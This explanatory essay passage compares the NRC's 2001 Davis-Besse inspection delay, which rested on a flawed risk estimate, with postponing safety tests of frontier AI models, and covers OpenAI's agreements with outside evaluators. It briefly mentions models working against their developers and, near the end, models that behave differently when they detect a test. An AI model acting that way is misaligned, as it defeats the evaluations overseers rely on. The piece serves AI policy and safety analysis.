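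Developers can also shorten the wait by letting outside evaluators start during training. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, with access to unfinished models, training data and researchers. It will examine whether training gave the models any incentive to work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports but may not suppress a finding just because it is unfavourable.

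In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House accord it signed that month. The evaluators' first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so a company facing a six-week biology test would still have to arrange it separately.

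## Nuclear regulation and an inspection postponed on a risk estimate

Many methods for estimating AI risk come from nuclear engineering. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed the first probabilistic risk assessment of modern reactors in 1975, and such assessments have had a growing role in its decisions since the 1990s. In late 2001, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone a safety inspection by seven weeks, partly because of a low risk estimate. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes what the late inspection found as the industry's most serious safety issue since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

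### The request for more time

At Davis-Besse, water under high pressure cools the nuclear fuel inside a steel vessel. The vessel's lid, called the head, is about 15 centimetres thick, and in 2001 it had 69 tubes, or nozzles, passing through it. Most held control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but can corrode steel.

In spring 2001, the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles. A nozzle with such a crack can snap. The pressure would then eject it, and cooling water would escape through the hole. If the backup cooling also failed, the reactor core could melt.

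In August, the NRC sent a bulletin to plant operators, asking those whose reactors most resembled Oconee's to plan an inspection by 31 December or explain why their reactors would remain safe without one. Those operators had to reply but did not have to inspect, so the inspection was not yet strictly a required test. But the NRC could order a plant to shut down, and it drafted such an order for Davis-Besse.

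FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, wanted to postpone the inspection until it shut the reactor down for refuelling on 31 March 2002. At the end of November, when the commissioners already had the draft order, NRC officials asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day, FirstEnergy offered to run the reactor slightly cooler, assign an operator to start emergency cooling in an accident, and shut down by 16 February. The NRC accepted within days.

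One NRC official told GAO that these concessions were "window dressing", because a temperature drop of 7 degrees Fahrenheit would hardly slow the cracking in seven weeks. NRC staff did think a dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly, but they later learned that FirstEnergy had planned to give the task to someone with other duties.

In March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy found a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel, probably over several years, and left only a stainless steel lining about 5 millimetres thick. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack. There was no accident, but the plant stayed closed for two years.

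### How the NRC arrived at 1 in 200,000

The NRC multiplied two numbers and then adjusted the result for the length of the delay:

- probability that a nozzle breaks off and causes a major leak: 1 in 50 per year
- probability that such a leak damages the core: 1 in 370
- added probability of core damage from both: about 1 in 18,500 per year
- added probability over seven weeks: about 1 in 200,000

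FirstEnergy estimated the probability of a major leak at about 1 in 390 per year. The NRC thought the records of the company's 1998 and 2000 inspections were too poor to rely on, and its own estimate was almost eight times higher.

The NRC then made two adjustments in the other direction. Three nuclear engineers who reviewed the estimate for GAO found that an NRC analyst had lowered the calculated leak frequency from 3.4% a year to 2% to reflect a "best estimate". In 2004, the NRC could not explain this change more fully. The NRC also rounded the result for the seven weeks down from 7 in a million to 5 in a million. Without these two changes, the estimate would have been about 12 in a million, or 1 in 84,000.

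FirstEnergy's own analysis had a more basic flaw. It left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head because an engineering study had concluded they were not susceptible to this kind of cracking. The inspection found cracks through the walls of three of them.

### Missing corrosion and missing uncertainty

The most serious flaw in the NRC's estimate was that it covered broken nozzles but ignored corrosion of the head. NRC staff believed that water leaking at about 600 degrees Fahrenheit would flash into steam and leave dry, harmless crystals. But evaporation concentrates the acid in the remaining liquid, and tests had shown that the concentrated acid could eat away about 10 centimetres of steel a year. The NRC had recognised in 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head, but some analyses suggested that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to become dangerous.

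There were also warning signs at the plant. A FirstEnergy engineer had shown an NRC inspector a photograph of rust-coloured streaks on the head, but the inspector did not realise what they meant and did not report them.

In a letter responding to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) defended its assumption with evidence from six similar reactors. Their nozzles had leaked too, but the leaks had left only small, dry deposits and had not corroded the heads. The NRC had also understood that FirstEnergy had tried to clean the Davis-Besse head during earlier shutdowns. An NRC task force later found evidence inconsistent with information FirstEnergy had supplied.

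In the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), written for the agency's safety advisers, the consultant K. N. Fleming calls the belief that the crystals were harmless a typical modelling assumption. Nobody had verified it, yet the analysts treated it as 100% certain in the risk assessment. Fleming thinks they should at least have calculated how the risk would change if it was wrong.

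The NRC did not calculate the uncertainty in its estimate. It told GAO's engineers that its results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but gave no basis for this. The engineers thought a proper analysis would have shown so much uncertainty that the estimate was of questionable value. But even a wide uncertainty interval would have been misleading if it had covered only the cracks and not the corrosion.

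### Two figures for the same risk

The NRC and GAO disagree about whether the estimate met the NRC's guidelines. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC wrote for changes to a plant's licence, limits how much a change may raise the yearly frequency of core damage. The NRC generally accepts an increase below 1 in a million. It asks for more analysis if the increase is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, and normally refuses anything higher.

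GAO compares the limits with the yearly rate of 5.4 in 100,000, which is more than five times the highest acceptable increase and would have roughly doubled the plant's normal risk of core damage. The NRC calls this rate an intermediate step, because it never considered letting the plant run for a whole year without inspection. The NRC averages the added risk over the year, which gives 5 in a million, within the middle band.

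GAO's engineers compare this with a motorist who drives at 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time and leaves the car in the garage the rest. The average speed is 10 miles per hour, but the police would still be right to issue a ticket. GAO also found no record of the NRC using this average before February 2004, by which time GAO had already challenged the higher figure.

Seven weeks of added risk is less than a year of it, as the NRC says, but its method would make almost any short danger acceptable if analysts averaged it over a long enough period. The lower figure also does not prove that the risk was acceptable, because it is only half the upper limit. The NRC itself suggested that the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, and if the true risk had been that much higher, it would have reached or exceeded the limit.

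The NRC has another guide for temporary changes, such as running a plant while a piece of safety equipment is out of service. It limits the total added probability of core damage to 1 in 2 million. At the rate the NRC estimated for Davis-Besse, the plant would have reached that limit in about three and a half days. The delay lasted 47 days. The NRC replies that the limit applies only to equipment outages. GAO accepts that the guide was not directly relevant, but says an NRC official involved in the decision had cited it.

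### Money, proof and missing records

In December 2002, the NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency had made the decision largely to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy. The NRC disputed the finding. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the agency's position, because the NRC had kept no minutes of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC did not send FirstEnergy its written reasons until a year later.

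Considering the cost of an early shutdown can be legitimate. But GAO's engineers found that FirstEnergy had pressed for a delay for financial reasons and that no one had presented a cost-benefit analysis, so if money influenced the decision, outsiders had no figures to check.

GAO also criticises the standard of proof. NRC officials thought the plant was probably leaking, which its licence did not allow, but believed they needed more direct evidence to order a shutdown for that reason. GAO calls this a "Catch-22" because they could get that evidence only by shutting the plant down and inspecting it. The NRC says its lawyers had no objection to the order it drafted, and that it dropped the order for other reasons. A regulator that must find an "imminent" danger before it can stop an untested AI model could face the same problem.

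### Whether the delay was a mistake

GAO does not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time. Fleming goes further and argues that including corrosion would have made the risk estimate much higher, but that it would probably still have shown a small risk from a short delay, "albeit highly uncertain". The corrosion had already lasted at least four years, so seven more weeks added only about 3% to the time the plant spent in danger, although the danger was greatest at the end.

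GAO's engineers disagree. They think the risk was probably unacceptable and that a proper estimate would have shown the need for a prompt shutdown. An early calculation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested the lining would have held for at least another year. But the laboratory then tested a spare vessel head with an artificial cavity, and in one of two tests the lining burst below Davis-Besse's operating pressure. The cavity had not been discovered in November 2001, so nobody could have known then which result was closer to the truth.

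The NRC argues that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. This is true, but the earlier shutdown would also have ended the danger seven weeks sooner. The late inspection was still useful only because the lining held until then.

The inspection was also valuable because it revealed a hazard it was not designed to find. The NRC had asked operators to look for cracks, and a risk model could estimate the value of finding those, but not the value of finding corrosion that the analysts had ruled out. But Fleming notes that workers repairing the cracks might have missed the cavity, in which case the plant could have run until its next refuelling with the head still corroding.

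Fleming also argues that risk assessment did not cause the mistake. Engineers had accepted the same false assumption for years in traditional safety evaluations, which did not calculate probabilities. A regulator that banned probability estimates could therefore have made the same error. But insisting on the inspection date would have protected the regulator from it, since the inspection did not depend on the assumption.

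### When nuclear regulators relax the rules

Davis-Besse is unusual. By 2003, the NRC had approved several hundred changes based partly on risk assessments, many of which reduced inspections or allowed more time for repairs. Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets out five principles for such changes:

- The plant must still meet the regulations, unless the operator is openly asking to change them.
- It must keep its defence in depth, meaning several independent barriers against an accident.
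- It must keep enough safety margin, so that parts can withstand more than they are expected to face.
- Any increase in risk must be small.
- The operator must monitor the effects of the change.

The risk estimate is therefore only one of five considerations. In September 2001, NRC staff thought Davis-Besse met only the first principle. In its written evaluation of December 2002, the NRC claimed that the plant met four and did not address the fifth, monitoring. In 2004, the NRC told GAO that monitoring was not relevant to such a short delay. GAO could not work out how the NRC had changed its mind. The guide does not explain how to weigh the principles against each other.

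Emergency diesel generators, which power safety equipment if a plant loses its outside supply, are a more successful example. Plants typically had to repair a broken generator within three days or shut down, but the NRC extended this limit to between 10 and 14 days at many plants. Operators justify longer repair times with the same kind of risk assessment they use to justify longer intervals between tests.

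Under the limit of 1 in 2 million, a generator can be out of service for three days if the plant's yearly rate of core damage rises by no more than about 6 in 100,000 during that time. For 14 days, the rate can rise by no more than about 1.3 in 100,000. A longer repair time is therefore acceptable only if the plant is safer without the generator than it would need to be for a three-day repair.

Fleming gives several reasons for the success of these extensions. Analysts knew how a missing generator would affect the rest of the plant, and the calculated increases in risk were small. Operators could offset them, for example by avoiding work on nearby electrical equipment during a repair. They could also do more maintenance while the reactor was running, so that more generators were available during refuelling.

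Risk assessments have also reduced the number of pipe welds that plants must inspect. Years of experience had shown that the old inspections rarely found damage at the required locations, and each one exposed workers to radiation. Calculating how fewer inspections would affect the risk was much harder, and the industry and the NRC spent many years developing methods for it. After Davis-Besse, Fleming recommended checking whether these methods had failed to account for corrosion.

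The owners of the South Texas plant went furthest, using risk assessments to justify most of its repair times and test intervals. They did so only after paying for a detailed assessment and an outside review by Sandia National Laboratories, which most other operators thought too expensive. A developer that wants to use a risk estimate to postpone a test could similarly be required to pay for better evidence first.

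The NRC also has a standard rule for routine equipment tests that an operator discovers it has missed. The operator has 24 hours or the normal interval between tests, whichever is longer, to do the test before it must treat the equipment as out of order. For a monthly test, that means up to a month. If the operator needs more than 24 hours, it must assess and manage the risk. The rule is lenient partly because such tests usually confirm that the equipment works. It is meant for honest oversights, and an operator may not use it simply because a test is inconvenient.

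Estimates can also reveal dangers that a fixed rule misses. The Callaway plant's proposed new method for repairing steam generator tubes met every existing requirement, but NRC staff estimated that it could noticeably increase the risk of a large release of radiation in a severe accident. Fleming praises the staff for looking beyond the rules and concludes that meeting the existing requirements does not prove that a plant is safe enough.

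### How frontier AI compares

The diesel generators and the Davis-Besse nozzles were at the same kind of plant, under the same regulator. A new frontier model is more like the nozzles.

| | Diesel generators | Davis-Besse nozzles | New frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure data | Long operating experience | 16 leaks in about 15 years of operation at similar reactors, but none that had corroded the head | Tests of earlier models, but no record of catastrophes |
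| Stability | Familiar equipment with a known role | Slow cracking and unnoticed corrosion | New abilities, and new uses after release |
| Who makes the estimate | The operator, with NRC review | The NRC, partly from the operator's data | Usually the developer |
| Ability to stop | Shut down the reactor | Shut down the reactor | Withdraw a hosted model, but not published weights |

Every similar reactor had leaked, which showed that a leak at Davis-Besse was likely, but not how much damage it would do. The mistake was to assume that it would be as harmless as the others, when Davis-Besse differed in having a layer of deposits that nobody had properly examined. Developers make a similar assumption when they infer that a new model is safe because an earlier or less capable one was. The EU's code of practice reduces this danger by requiring fresh measurements of the new model, but those measurements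 must cover whatever makes the model different.

A test result for a fixed AI model could stay valid for longer than an inspection of a reactor's ageing steel, because the model's weights do not corrode. But developers keep updating their models, and users connect them to new tools and find new ways round their safeguards.

The NRC was far more independent and better equipped than the bodies that now test AI. It had about 2,900 employees, a budget of $626 million in 2004 and inspectors based at every operating plant. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about $10 million a year. Yet the NRC relied on the operator for important information and lacked the in-house expertise to calculate how likely a nozzle was to break off. If a regulator with these resources could misjudge one component of a familiar machine, a small AI agency should be cautious about approving a postponement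 based on a developer's figures.

An independent regulator must also be willing to act. In its first 28 years, the NRC used an enforcement order to shut down an operating plant only once, in 1987, at another plant where it had found control room staff asleep. The power to switch off a model may achieve little if officials are equally reluctant to use it.

Shutting down a reactor ends most of the immediate danger, but it cannot recover radiation that has already escaped. Nuclear plants therefore have emergency cooling and a containment building, and the NRC estimated that only about 1 in 370 major leaks would damage the core. An AI developer can add filters, monitoring and account checks, but a single method might defeat several of these at once. The developer would need to test them together before claiming that they provided the same kind of protection as a nuclear plant's safeguards.

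### Where the comparison fails

Davis-Besse was already running when the NRC asked for the inspection. Its case is therefore more like a request to keep a released model online while the developer prepares for a newly demanded test than a request to release a model for the first time. A new reactor cannot start without a licence, so nuclear regulation offers less support for skipping a test before release than the Davis-Besse extension might suggest.

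Testing is also less disruptive for AI, which weakens the case for postponing it. FirstEnergy had to stop producing electricity to inspect the vessel head, whereas a developer can test a copy of a new model while customers keep using the old one. The developer still loses sales by releasing the new model later.

Nuclear analysts also know which accident they want to prevent. Core damage is a physical event, and engineers can trace many of the ways that pumps, pipes and operators could fail and cause it. AI has no equivalent, since the harm could be an epidemic, a cyberattack or something that nobody has described. A limit such as 1 in 100,000 a year would be hard to apply to AI until people agreed on which harms to count.

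Harm from AI may also have causes that adapt to safeguards and tests, which boric acid corrosion does not. People who want to misuse a model will search for gaps in its safeguards and share what they find, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Past failure rates are less useful when the causes of failure can adapt, so a method that works well for diesel generators may give false confidence about AI.
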